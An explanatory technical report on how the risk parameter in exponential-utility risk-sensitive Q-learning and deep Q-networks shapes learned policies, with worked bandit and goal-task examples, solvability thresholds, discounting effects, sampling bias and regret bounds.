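# How the risk parameter affects risk-sensitive Q-learning and deep Q-networks, and why agents learn undesirable policies

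## Risk-sensitive Q-learning and what its parameter does

Risk-sensitive Q-learning algorithms take into account how much outcomes vary as well as how good they are on average. They belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary Q-learning ranks actions by the average total reward that follows them. The risk-sensitive versions use an exponential function in this calculation, and a number called the risk parameter, λ, sets its shape. A negative λ makes the agent avoid variable outcomes, a positive λ makes it seek them, and a λ close to zero makes it rank actions by average reward, as ordinary Q-learning does.

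Using one parameter, λ, to represent every attitude to risk is convenient in theory, but λ is hard to set in practice. In *Risk Sensitivity with Exponential Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's dissertation at the University of São Paulo, Pereira Neto (2023) ran Q-learning and its neural-network version across a range of λ values. At some values, the agents settled on a different policy from the one that exact calculation gives for the same λ. At others, they settled on different policies from one run to the next or never learned to reach the goal.

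### The decision problem and the ordinary algorithms

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each next state given only the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. If there is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Some problems also have a goal state, and a policy that brings the agent there is called a proper policy.

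When the transition probabilities are known, value iteration finds the best policy by computation alone. It starts from arbitrary values V(s) for the states and repeats, for every state s,

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where R is the reward, T the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. It stops once the values hardly move. Nothing in this procedure depends on luck, which makes its answer a good yardstick for policies that an agent has learned from experience.

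Q-learning works without the probabilities. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each standing for the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It takes an action, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The bracket holds the temporal-difference error, which is the new target minus the current estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Any one sample may be unusually high or low, so a small α averages over many of them. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. Under mild assumptions and with suitable learning rates, the table converges to the true values, as Bäuerle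 and Jaśkiewicz (2023) note in their survey of the field, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*.

A table of Q-values is impractical when the state is an image, because almost every image is new. The deep Q-network (DQN) therefore replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. Two additions stabilize training. A replay memory stores recent transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and the network trains on random batches from it. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies the values of next states, and the algorithm updates this copy only periodically so that the training target does not shift with each correction.

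### From the average to the certainty equivalent

None of these methods distinguishes a safe reward from a gamble with the same average. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of a sure 50 against a 5 per cent chance of 1000. Both are worth 50 on average, and most people take the sure 50. To capture that choice, the exponential approach converts each return x into a utility,

U(x) = sign(λ) exp(λx)

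and ranks policies by expected utility. The sign in front makes U rise with x whether λ is positive or negative, so more reward is always better. For negative λ the curve flattens as it rises, and a loss then costs more utility than an equal gain adds. For positive λ it steepens, with the opposite effect.

Utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to convert the result back into reward. The certainty equivalent is the sure reward that the agent values as much as the uncertain return:

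(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)]

where E stands for the average over outcomes. The literature also calls it the entropic risk measure. An agent whose certainty equivalent lies below the average return is risk-averse, and one whose certainty equivalent lies above it is risk-seeking.

The value of the gamble on 1000 depends strongly on λ. It is about 32 at λ = −0.001 and about 82 at λ = 0.001. At λ = −1 it is 0.05, so the agent would prefer any larger certain reward to the gamble, while at λ = 1 it is 997. Because λ is measured per unit of reward, a value such as −1 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying λ by 100.

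*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula and approximates it for small λ as the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. When λ is close to zero, the agent therefore trades average reward against variance at a fixed rate. When λ is further from zero, skewness and all the higher moments also matter, and the approximation can be badly wrong.

As λ approaches zero, the certainty equivalent tends to the average return. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the utility instead approaches a constant, 1 from one side and −1 from the other, so setting λ to zero in the formula does not give the risk-neutral problem. The preference remains well defined as λ approaches zero, but the differences in utility that the agent would need to detect it shrink in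 proportion to λ.

### Where the criterion comes from

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) set out to maximise the "certain equivalent reward" of a decision process with constant risk sensitivity. They used value iteration for processes of finite length. For processes that never end, they developed a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz consider this the first work in the field and the source of its name. They also note that many authors have since used "risk-sensitive" as a synonym for the exponential criterion.

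Constant risk sensitivity is what singles out the exponential. It means that if every prize in a lottery goes up by 10, the certainty equivalent goes up by exactly 10. According to *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a reader's summary of the 1972 paper, only linear and exponential utilities have this "delta property". In a sequential problem without discounting it has a large practical benefit: the reward that an agent has already collected multiplies every future utility by the same factor, so it cannot change which action is best. The agent can decide from its current state alone, with no running total. Value iteration survives with one change, which is to average utilities in place of values:

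U(V(s)) ← max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) U( R(s, a) + γ V(s′) )

With discounting, an agent that applies the exponential criterion to the whole return becomes more risk-neutral over time. If the return is r + γG, where G is everything after the first step, then exp(λ(r + γG)) equals exp(λr) times exp(λγG). The second reward therefore has a risk parameter of λγ, the third has λγ², and so on towards zero. Because of this, the agent's best action in a given state can depend on the time step, so Zhang and colleagues compute policies that vary for an initial number of periods and then stay fixed.

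The alternative to taking one certainty equivalent of the whole return is to take one at every step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, treat the two as different modelling choices. The step-by-step version always has a stationary optimal policy. It also tends to keep the agent out of risky states, whereas the whole-return version may let the agent pass through them as long as the overall risk stays under control. Whether the extra caution is desirable depends on the application. Pereira Neto defines the certainty equivalent on the whole discounted return, but the value iteration above reuses the same V at every step, so under discounting it solves a step-by-step problem. With γ = 1 or a single decision, the two versions agree.

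All of this assumes known transition probabilities. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the exponential utility of returns had no obvious algorithm for learning from samples alone. Several such algorithms now exist, and Pereira Neto compares three. One averages exponentiated values, another applies the exponential to the temporal-difference error, and the third weights that error by a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of itself.

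### Signs differ from paper to paper

In this report, a negative λ always means risk aversion. Pereira Neto uses the same convention, as do Fei and colleagues, but many others reverse it, and Mortensen and Talebi note in a footnote that the field has no consensus. The reversed convention dates back to the 1972 paper, whose utility is given in a summary as −sign(γ) exp(−γv), so a positive γ means risk aversion. In that formula γ is the risk parameter, though it usually denotes the discount factor.

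| Work | Symbol for the risk parameter | Risk-averse when it is | Conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira Neto | λ | negative | none |
| Fei and colleagues | β | negative | λ = β |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | γ | positive | λ = −γ |
| Mortensen and Talebi | β | positive | λ = −β |
| Zhang and colleagues, for costs | γ | positive | λ = −γ |

The last row contradicts the paper's own labels. Zhang and colleagues call positive parameter values risk-seeking, but their agent minimises the expected exponential of a cost. With the parameter set to 1, a sure cost of 1 scores e, about 2.72, and a fair coin toss between costs of 0 and 2 scores (1 + e²)/2, about 4.19. The agent therefore takes the sure cost, which is the risk-averse choice. For anyone carrying a parameter value from one paper to another, a check like this is safer than relying on the label.

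### A problem with an exact answer

The smallest problem that shows the effect of λ is a bandit, a one-step choice between gambles, called arms. Pereira Neto uses a bandit with two arms. Arm 0 always gives reward r0. Arm 1 gives r1 − 1, r1 or r1 + 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its reward has mean r1 and variance 0.5.

The certainty equivalent of Arm 0 is simply r0. For Arm 1 the expected exponential is

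exp(λ r1) × [ 0.25 exp(−λ) + 0.5 + 0.25 exp(λ) ]

The two outer terms in the bracket add up to half the hyperbolic cosine of λ, so the bracket equals (1 + cosh λ)/2, which is the same as cosh²(λ/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives

certainty equivalent of Arm 1 = r1 + (2/λ) log cosh(λ/2)

A hyperbolic cosine is at least 1, so its logarithm is never negative, and the adjustment to r1 has the same sign as λ. The following table compares the exact adjustment with its mean-and-variance approximation, which is λ/4 for this arm.

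| λ | Exact adjustment to r1 | Approximation λ/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| −0.5 | −0.124 | −0.125 |
| −2 | −0.434 | −0.500 |
| −5 | −0.725 | −1.250 |

For positive λ, the adjustments are the same size but positive. The approximation is close down to about λ = −0.5, visibly off at −2, and absurd at −5, where it values the arm below its worst payout. The exact adjustment never falls below −1, because even an infinitely cautious agent values a gamble at its worst payout.

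The agent switches arms where the two certainty equivalents are equal. At λ = −0.5 it takes Arm 1 only if r1 exceeds r0 by more than 0.124, and at λ = −5 only if the gap exceeds 0.725. If Arm 1's average reward is fixed at 0.3 above the other arm's, the agent prefers Arm 1 at every λ above roughly −1.28 and refuses it at every λ below. Although the valuation changes smoothly with λ, the choice changes abruptly at that point. In a problem with only a few sensible policies, wide ranges of λ will therefore produce identical behaviour, while a small change across a switching point will produce a different policy.

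Pereira Neto maps these choices by varying r0 and r1 between −0.5 and 0.5 at eight values of λ. Since the adjustment does not depend on r1, the border between "take Arm 0" and "take Arm 1" should be a straight line parallel to the diagonal r0 = r1, and changing λ should only shift it. His value-iteration maps for the certainty equivalent have this form. At λ = −5, the formula favours Arm 1 only in a corner covering about 4 per cent of the square, which fits his remark that the agent picks the sure arm almost everywhere. If an algorithm that targets the certainty equivalent produces a tilted or displaced border, the error comes from the learning.

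### Three ways to end up with a bad policy

Pereira Neto uses "undesirable policies" for learned policies that differ from the one value iteration finds at the same λ. The term also fits learned policies that never reach the goal, but it is best limited to these two cases. A user can dislike a policy for other reasons, and better learning would not remove all of those reasons.

First, the user may choose a λ that does not match their own attitude to risk. At λ = −5 the bandit agent turns down an arm that pays 0.7 more on average than the sure reward and whose worst payout is only 0.3 below it. This choice is optimal for λ = −5, but few people who chose −5 as a moderately cautious setting would agree with it. The same λ can also be mild in one problem and extreme in another, as the gamble on 1000 showed. More samples and a better optimiser only bring the agent closer to the behaviour the user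 did not want. The remedy is to choose a different λ or a different criterion.

A second possibility is that the problem has no finite solution at the chosen λ, because the certainty equivalent is finite only when the expected utility is. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and has an even chance of finishing at each step. It finishes after two steps on average, so its average return is −2. An episode of n steps has probability 0.5^n, and its exponential utility has magnitude exp(|λ| n). Once |λ| reaches log 2, about 0.69, the utility grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, so the expected utility diverges. The certainty equivalent is therefore minus infinity for every λ at or below −log 2. If this is true of all policies, the criterion cannot rank them, and an algorithm has no finite solution to converge to. When rewards are bounded, either discounting or a fixed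 limit on episode length prevents this. The problem arises in undiscounted tasks where an episode can run indefinitely, which are a common way to model reaching a goal.

The learner can also miss a solution that exists and expresses what the user wants. Ordinary Q-learning can fail this way too, after too few episodes or with a poor learning rate. The exponential adds other problems: it can let rare outcomes dominate the average the agent is estimating, and it can produce numbers too large for the computer to store. Fei and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of learners, the difficulty of learning must in the worst case grow exponentially with the size of λ and the length of the episode. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* describes the existing updates for this criterion as high-variance and numerically unstable in another family of algorithms, which adjust the policy directly.

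Evidence about one of these failures is little help in diagnosing the others. Comparing Q-learning with value iteration at the same λ can reveal that Q-learning missed a solution, but it can't show that λ was a sensible choice, because both methods use it. A proof that the expected utility is finite shows that a solution exists, but not that an agent will learn it in 300 episodes, the number Pereira Neto allowed in his larger test problem. A run that never reaches the goal is the hardest to interpret, because it can happen either when no solution exists or when the agent fails to learn one. When the transition probabilities are known, running value iteration at the same λ is the natural first check, because it removes sampling error.

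## Theory: which parameter values give a solvable problem

Running value iteration at the chosen λ is a useful check only if the problem has a solution at that λ. In a goal problem without discounting, the transition probabilities and rewards determine for which values of λ a solution exists. With discounting and bounded rewards, a solution exists for every λ, but the discounted and undiscounted problems can have different best policies at the same λ.

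### The finiteness threshold

Suppose a task costs 1 per try, each try fails with probability 0.25, and the agent repeats it until it succeeds. It needs exactly n tries with probability 0.75 × 0.25^(n−1), and 1.33 tries on average. For a negative λ, the expected exponential of the cost is

E[exp(|λ| n)] = 0.75 exp(|λ|) × (1 + q + q² + …), where q = 0.25 exp(|λ|)

Each term is q times the one before, so the expectation is 0.75 exp(|λ|) / (1 − q) if q is below 1 and infinite otherwise. q reaches 1 at |λ| = log 4, about 1.386. The certainty-equivalent cost is the logarithm of the expectation, divided by |λ|.

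| λ | q | Certainty-equivalent cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 0.68 | 1.85 |
| −1.3 | 0.92 | 2.70 |
| −1.38 | 0.994 | 4.47 |
| −1.39 | 1.004 | infinite |

These costs show little sign of the threshold until λ is very close to it. Near the threshold, small errors in the model also matter a great deal. If the failure probability were 0.2525 instead of 0.25, the cost at λ = −1.38 would be infinite.

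For other tasks of this kind, the threshold for |λ| is −log(failure probability) divided by the penalty per try. If each try has a 0.9 probability of failure and a penalty of 1, the task takes ten tries on average and the threshold is about 0.105. Even a seemingly mild setting such as λ = −0.2 then gives no finite value.

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves the general version for undiscounted processes in which every stationary policy eventually ends the episode. It allows positive and negative rewards in the same problem, which earlier work had ruled out. For a process with many states, a matrix replaces q. Its entry for a move from s to s′ is the probability of the move multiplied by exp(λ × reward), so with a single state the matrix is the number q. A policy has a finite value exactly when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest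 absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

They show that some stationary deterministic policy attains the best achievable value whenever that value is finite. Exponential versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming can compute this policy. Their proofs also rely on an older result that guarantees a range of small |λ| in which the values stay finite. The theory therefore excludes only values of λ too far from zero for the task.

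Few risk measures lead to policies this simple. Su and colleagues note that value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, two measures common in finance, require policies that depend on the history of the episode. A policy optimal for the exponential criterion is also optimal for every subproblem that can arise along the way. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) contrasts the exponential criterion with other risk measures in this respect.

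### Extreme caution and numerical traps

A problem can still be solvable when one of its policies has an infinite value. Suppose the agent in the repeated task can also take a route that always reaches the goal, at a cost of 2. The two options are equally good when exp(|λ|) = 3, so the agent keeps trying while |λ| is below log 3 (about 1.10) and takes the sure route above that. The problem now has a solution for every negative λ, including those with |λ| above log 4.

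The switching point moves little as the cost of the sure route rises. It is 1.3833 at a cost of 5, and at a cost of 10 it matches log 4 (1.38629) to five decimal places. A user who wants the agent to accept a sure cost of 5 but refuse one of 10 therefore has to set the risk parameter within a window about 0.003 wide. Theory permits all these settings, but nobody could choose among them by intuition.

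Planning researchers call a λ feasible if at least one policy has a finite expected cost under it. Several algorithms find the best policy once the user supplies a feasible λ. In *Finding Feasible Policies for Extreme Risk-Averse Agents in Probabilistic Planning*, Condori Fernandez, De Barros and colleagues (2020) looked for the extreme feasible λ and the corresponding extremely risk-averse policy. Their method outperformed the only earlier one on three benchmark domains and solved larger problems. In the repeated task without a sure route, the feasible range runs up to log 4 but does not include it, so for any feasible λ there is a slightly more cautious one that is also feasible.

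Value iteration can appear to converge even when λ is infeasible. When |λ| is above the threshold, each sweep of the repeated task eventually adds about 1 − (log 4)/|λ| to the estimated cost, so the estimate grows without bound. The increase per sweep is easy to notice at λ = −2, where it is 0.31, but at λ = −1.4 it is only 0.0098. A program that starts from zero and stops when values change by less than 0.01 would then halt after about 280 sweeps and report a cost of 6.6, although the true cost is infinite. Tightening the tolerance reveals the problem, as does computing the spectral radius for the policy that value iteration returned.

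Rounding is a further concern, because exp(λ) is usually irrational. Su and colleagues leave open how sensitive their algorithms are to input errors. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) studies how hard the optimal value is to compute when rewards are never negative. With e as the base of the exponential, its method for deciding whether the optimal value exceeds a given bound depends on an unproved conjecture in number theory. Approximating the value is much easier. For an ordinary decision process, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the model, the number of digits and the magnitude of the rewards.

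### Signs and scale

The threshold above applies to risk-averse agents that incur costs. A risk-averse agent with non-negative rewards has no such threshold, because exp(λ × return) then lies between 0 and 1. Baier and colleagues point out that the certainty equivalent remains meaningful even when the average return is infinite. For example, if an agent has an even chance of receiving 1 per step forever or nothing, its average return is infinite, but at λ = −1 its certainty equivalent is log 2, about 0.69.

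The same arithmetic can lead a risk-seeking agent to choose a route that may never reach the goal when rewards are negative. Suppose one route always reaches the goal, with a return of −5. Another gives a reward of −1 and reaches the goal half the time, but otherwise traps the agent in a loop with a reward of −1 per step forever. Being trapped has a return of minus infinity, but for positive λ its exponential is zero. The second route's certainty equivalent is therefore −1 − (log 2)/λ, which is −1.69 at λ = 1, compared with −5 for the first. For every λ above about 0.17, the exact solution is to take the second route and miss the goal half the time. Su and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that every stationary policy ends the episode. Without that assumption, the optimal policy under this criterion may not be proper, even if the agent learns without error.

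Because λ is measured per unit of reward, the thresholds also depend on the scale of the rewards. If each try in the repeated task gives a reward of −100 instead of −1, the threshold for |λ| falls from 1.386 to 0.0139, and λ = −1, which gave a moderate value of −1.85 before, no longer gives a finite value. Multiplying the rewards by a constant to make training easier therefore changes the problem unless λ is divided by the same constant. Larger rewards also make numerical overflow more likely. Su and colleagues name scale dependence and the difficulty of interpreting λ as the two main limitations of the entropic measure in practice. They prefer entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which has neither.

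Adding a constant to every reward can also affect whether a problem is solvable. In a task of fixed length, the constant changes all returns equally, so the agent's choices stay the same. In a goal problem, the return of a longer episode includes the constant more times. In the repeated task, adding 0.5 to each reward halves the penalty per try and doubles the threshold to 2.77. A designer who adds a bonus or penalty per step to speed up learning can therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable, or the reverse.

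### Discounting creates two different problems

When an agent applies the exponential criterion to the whole discounted return, its effective risk parameter shrinks to λγ^t after t steps. With λ = −1 and γ = 0.9, it is −0.35 after ten steps.

For example, suppose an agent in the two-armed bandit pulls an arm at every step, with γ = 0.9 and λ = −5, and the risky arm pays 0.3 more on average than the sure one. The agent prefers the risky arm only when the effective parameter is above about −1.28. This parameter starts at −5 and first exceeds that value at the fourteenth pull, where it is −1.27. Although the arms stay the same, the best policy for the whole discounted return is therefore to take the sure arm thirteen times and the risky arm from then on.

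Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example with the same pattern. A risk-neutral agent always prefers action f, whose average reward is 2, compared with 1.4 for action g. Under the exponential criterion, the best policy takes g once and f from then on. They also cite Jaquette's 1976 theorem that, with finitely many states, an optimal policy for this criterion must eventually become stationary. This can fail with infinitely many states.

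Write V_λ(s) for the best certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return from state s, and CE_λ for the certainty equivalent over possible next states. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, these values satisfy

V_λ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ CE_λγ( V_λγ(s′) ) ]

The value at λ depends on the value at λγ, so no single table of state values solves the equation.

In the step-by-step version, known as the recursive criterion, the parameter does not shrink. Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz (2017) derive it from the standard discounted recursion in economics, in which today's value is today's reward plus the discounted average of tomorrow's value. They replace that average with an exponential certainty equivalent:

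V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ CE_λ( V(s′) ) ]

Here the same V appears on both sides, so one table is enough. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Porteus took this step in 1975, in effect by replacing λγ with λ. Mortensen and Talebi prove that a stationary optimal policy also exists for risk-seeking agents, a case that the work they build on had left out.

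### Which of the two Q-learning solves

The exponential expected utility (EEU) update, one of Pereira Neto's three algorithms, averages the utilities of the targets r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and converts the average back into reward. If the estimates settle, they satisfy

Q(s, a) = CE_λ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

Now write V(s) for the largest Q-value in state s. When the reward depends only on the state and the action, it comes out of the certainty equivalent unchanged. The discount factor can also come out, provided that the parameter inside becomes λγ:

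V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ CE_λγ( V(s′) ) ]

V appears on both sides of the equation with the same parameter, so the parameter does not decay from step to step. For γ below 1, the EEU update therefore solves a recursive problem rather than maximising the certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return. It uses λγ where the recursion of Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz uses λ, so an EEU agent with λ = −1 and γ = 0.9 solves their problem with λ = −0.9.

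In the repeated bandit the reward is random, so the EEU update applies the full λ to it at every pull. At λ = −5 the EEU agent always takes the sure arm, while an agent that maximises the certainty equivalent of the whole return switches to the risky arm at the fourteenth pull. Evaluating the EEU agent against that policy would wrongly count the difference as a learning error. Pereira Neto's value iteration uses the same recursion as the EEU update, so his comparison between the two is fair.

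For certain problems, the recursive value may still be a workable approximation of the whole-return value, because of a bound cited in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*. The bound relates the two criteria when rewards are non-negative and every stationary policy is proper, and it involves the expected time to reach an absorbing state.

### Computing the whole-return policy

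Zhang and colleagues solve the whole-return problem directly. They keep a separate value for each state at each of the parameters λ, λγ, λγ² and so on, and cut the list off after N steps. Later costs have so little weight that the agent can take any fixed action from then on and stay within the error tolerance ε. N grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the method has an explicit rule for when to stop. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

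The stopping rule can accept a poor policy because its tolerance ε measures error in utility, not in reward. If costs are between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost lies between 0 and 10. At |λ| = 0.0005, the utilities of all policies are then within about 0.005 of each other, so a tolerance of 0.01 accepts any policy. Zhang and colleagues observe that their algorithm needs no iterations when |λ| is small enough, but this happens because the utilities are so close together, not because the problem has become easy. A large positive λ can cause the same failure. At λ = 1, sure costs of 5 and 10 have utilities of 0.0067 and 0.00005, which a tolerance of 0.01 cannot separate. Setting the tolerance on the certainty equivalent would avoid both failures.

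Pitera and Stettner (2026) analyse how stable optimal policies for the discounted criterion are under small changes in the risk parameter and the discount factor. This matters in practice because a policy may be optimal only in a narrow range of λ, as in the example with the sure route.

For a risk-neutral agent, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of termination at every step. Su and colleagues show that this equivalence fails for the exponential criterion, using a single-state process with a reward of −0.2 per step. The discounted return is not random, so its certainty equivalent is −2 for every λ. With random termination the average return is also −2, but the certainty equivalent falls as the agent becomes more risk-averse. At λ = −0.5 it is about −6.1, if the last step also gives the −0.2 reward, and below roughly λ = −0.53 it is minus infinity. An agent trained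 with a discount factor will therefore ignore the risk of a long episode, even if its designer wanted it to account for that risk.

### Large values and worst-case planning

A second way to write the certainty equivalent explains both the threshold and the behaviour at extreme λ. For negative λ,

certainty equivalent = min over q of [ average return under q + (1/|λ|) KL(q, p) ]

where p is the true distribution of outcomes and q is any altered one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are equal. One can picture an adversary who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent and pays a penalty for each change. For positive λ the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty enters with a minus sign, so the agent plans for favourable changes instead. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential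 Criteria*, use this duality to connect the exponential criterion with robustness. The idea of an opponent is older: Hernández-Hernández and Marcus (1996), in *Risk Sensitive Control of Markov Processes in Countable State Space*, turned the risk-sensitive planning equation into the equation of a stochastic game.

In the repeated task, the adversary's best choice is to raise the failure probability from 0.25 to q = 0.25 exp(|λ|), the same q as before. At λ = −1, the agent therefore values the task as if tries failed 68 per cent of the time. It would then need 3.12 tries on average, and subtracting the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives the certainty-equivalent cost of 1.85. If the adversary makes every try fail, its penalty is (log 4)/|λ| per try, while each failure adds 1 to the agent's cost. Once |λ| exceeds log 4, each failure adds more to the agent's cost than to the penalty, so the adversary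 can gain by prolonging the episode without limit, and the value becomes infinite.

The same formula guarantees that if the real environment's divergence from the model is at most d, the policy's average return is at least its certainty equivalent minus d/|λ|. In the repeated task at λ = −1, a divergence of 0.1 over the whole episode can raise the average cost to at most 1.95. The guarantee applies to a fixed policy whose certainty equivalent is known exactly, so it does not cover errors in learning that policy.

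As |λ| grows, the penalty for altering the probabilities goes to zero, and the agent plans for the worst outcome that can occur. The worst payout on the risky bandit arm has a true probability of 0.25, but the agent values the arm as if that probability were 0.39 at λ = −0.5, 0.78 at λ = −2 and 0.987 at λ = −5. In the limit, all that matters about a probability is whether it is zero. If the worst outcome is to fail forever, as in the repeated task, the agent has no usable plan in the limit.

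Even with bounded outcomes, a very large |λ| makes it hard to rank policies. If the worst possible outcome w has probability p, the certainty equivalent at large |λ| is close to w + log(1/p)/|λ|. If two policies have the same worst outcome, with probability 0.25 under one and 0.01 under the other, their certainty equivalents differ by about 3.2/|λ|. At λ = −50 the difference is 0.064, even though the first policy leads to the worst outcome 25 times as often. The safer policy still ranks higher in the exact solution, but a small numerical or sampling error can reverse the order.

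### From known probabilities to samples

All these results assume the agent knows the transition probabilities, and Mortensen and Talebi note that such analyses involve no statistical estimation. In the repeated task at λ = −1.3, the cost of 2.70 depends heavily on very long episodes. Under the adversary's altered odds, an episode takes 12 tries on average, but the real probability that it takes 12 or more is about 1 in 4 million.

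Suppose an agent estimates the cost by averaging exponentials over 300 episodes, as many as in Pereira Neto's larger test problem. About three times in four, none of those episodes will last longer than five tries. In those cases, if shorter episodes occur as often as expected, the estimate is about 1.9 instead of 2.70. At λ = −2, the same calculation gives about 2.4, although the true cost is infinite.

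## Theory: how many samples each parameter value demands

The sampling problem appears even in a single gamble, without endless episodes. Suppose an action gives a reward of −10 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is −0.01. At λ = −1, the expected exponential is 0.001 × e^10 + 0.999, or about 23.03, and the certainty equivalent is −log 23.03, or about −3.14. The −10 reward, which occurs about once in a thousand tries, contributes about 22.03 of the 23.03.

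An agent that tries the action 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the loss, in which case its estimate is exactly 0. If the loss occurs once, the average exponential is about 221 and the estimate is −5.40. More losses make the estimate lower, so no sample of 100 can give an estimate between 0 and −5.40, where the true value lies. The average estimate over all possible samples is −0.52.

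### Why the estimate is too optimistic

The average of the sampled exponentials is unbiased, but taking its logarithm introduces bias. Because the logarithm is concave, an average that is too low reduces it by more than an equally large error upwards raises it. The average logarithm is therefore below the logarithm of the true average. A risk-seeking agent, whose λ is positive, underestimates the certainty equivalent as a result, while a risk-averse agent overestimates it because dividing by a negative λ reverses the direction of the error. In both cases the average estimate lies between the true certainty equivalent and the average reward, so the agent looks closer to risk-neutral than it should for its λ.

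An early loss can also make the agent reject a gamble that is optimal in the exact solution. Suppose the alternative is a sure −4, which is worse than the gamble's exact value. If the loss occurs once in the first 100 tries, the estimate for the gamble is −5.40 and the agent switches to the sure −4. The estimate rises above −4 again only after about 311 more tries without a loss. If the agent now gambles only when exploring, say in 5 per cent of steps, those tries take about 6,200 steps. Early bad luck can therefore decide the policy for a whole training run, and two runs with the same λ can end with different policies.

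The number of samples N needed for a reliable estimate depends on the spread of the exponentials. For large N, the standard error of the estimated certainty equivalent is roughly σ/(μ|λ|√N), where σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the exponentials. The table gives the N that reduces this error to 0.1. The last column is for the gamble between 0 and −10 that needs the most samples, in which −10 has probability 1/(1 + exp(10|λ|)).

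| λ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Samples for this gamble | Samples for the hardest gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | −0.01 | 10 | 2,500 |
| −0.1 | −0.017 | 29 | 2,700 |
| −0.5 | −0.28 | 6,600 | 15,000 |
| −1 | −3.14 | 91,000 | 550,000 |
| −2 | −6.55 | 25,000 | 3 billion |

This gamble needs fewer samples at λ = −2 than at λ = −1 because the certainty equivalent is by then approaching the worst payout, and the exact probability of the loss matters less. The last column keeps growing because the hardest gamble changes with λ. The hardest gamble's loss has a probability of 27 per cent at λ = −0.1 and about 2 in a billion at λ = −2. The theorems below also bound the samples needed for the hardest problem at each λ, so a given task may need far fewer.

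Without a limit on episode length, the variance of the exponentials can be infinite. In the repeated task with a failure probability of 0.25, this variance depends on exp(2|λ|n), so it becomes infinite at |λ| = 0.693, half the threshold for the certainty equivalent itself. At λ = −1, the certainty equivalent is still finite, at a cost of 1.85, but the standard error is infinite and the usual 1/√N rule does not apply. The bounds below avoid this problem by assuming bounded rewards and either a fixed episode length or a discount factor.

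### The first regret bounds and their correction

In 2020, Fei and colleagues analysed learning over many steps. Their agent plays K episodes of H steps each, without discounting, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. They measure regret, the gap between the best policy's certainty equivalent and the current policy's, summed over all episodes. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average gap shrinks to zero.

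They proposed two algorithms. Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration (RSVI) stores all past transitions and averages exp(λ(r + V(s′))) for each state and action, while Risk-Sensitive Q-learning (RSQ) keeps a moving average of the same quantity. Both favor rarely tried actions with a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. For negative λ, the algorithms subtract the bonus from the averaged exponential, since a smaller exponential then means a higher value. The bonus must also grow with |λ|, because a more risk-sensitive agent's estimates are more uncertain after the same number of visits.

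With S states, A actions and T = KH steps in total, the regret of RSQ is at most of the order of

(exp(3|λ|H²) − 1) / (|λ|H²) × √(H⁴SAT)

apart from logarithmic terms. RSVI has the same first factor, multiplied by √(H³S²AT). The factor tends to 3 as λ approaches zero, which recovers known results for ordinary reinforcement learning. With H = 10 and |λ| = 0.1 it is already about 10^12. Regret can never exceed KH, even for an agent that learns nothing, and the RSQ bound improves on KH only after some 10^27 × SA episodes. The theorem therefore establishes that the agent eventually learns, but it is no help in planning an experiment.

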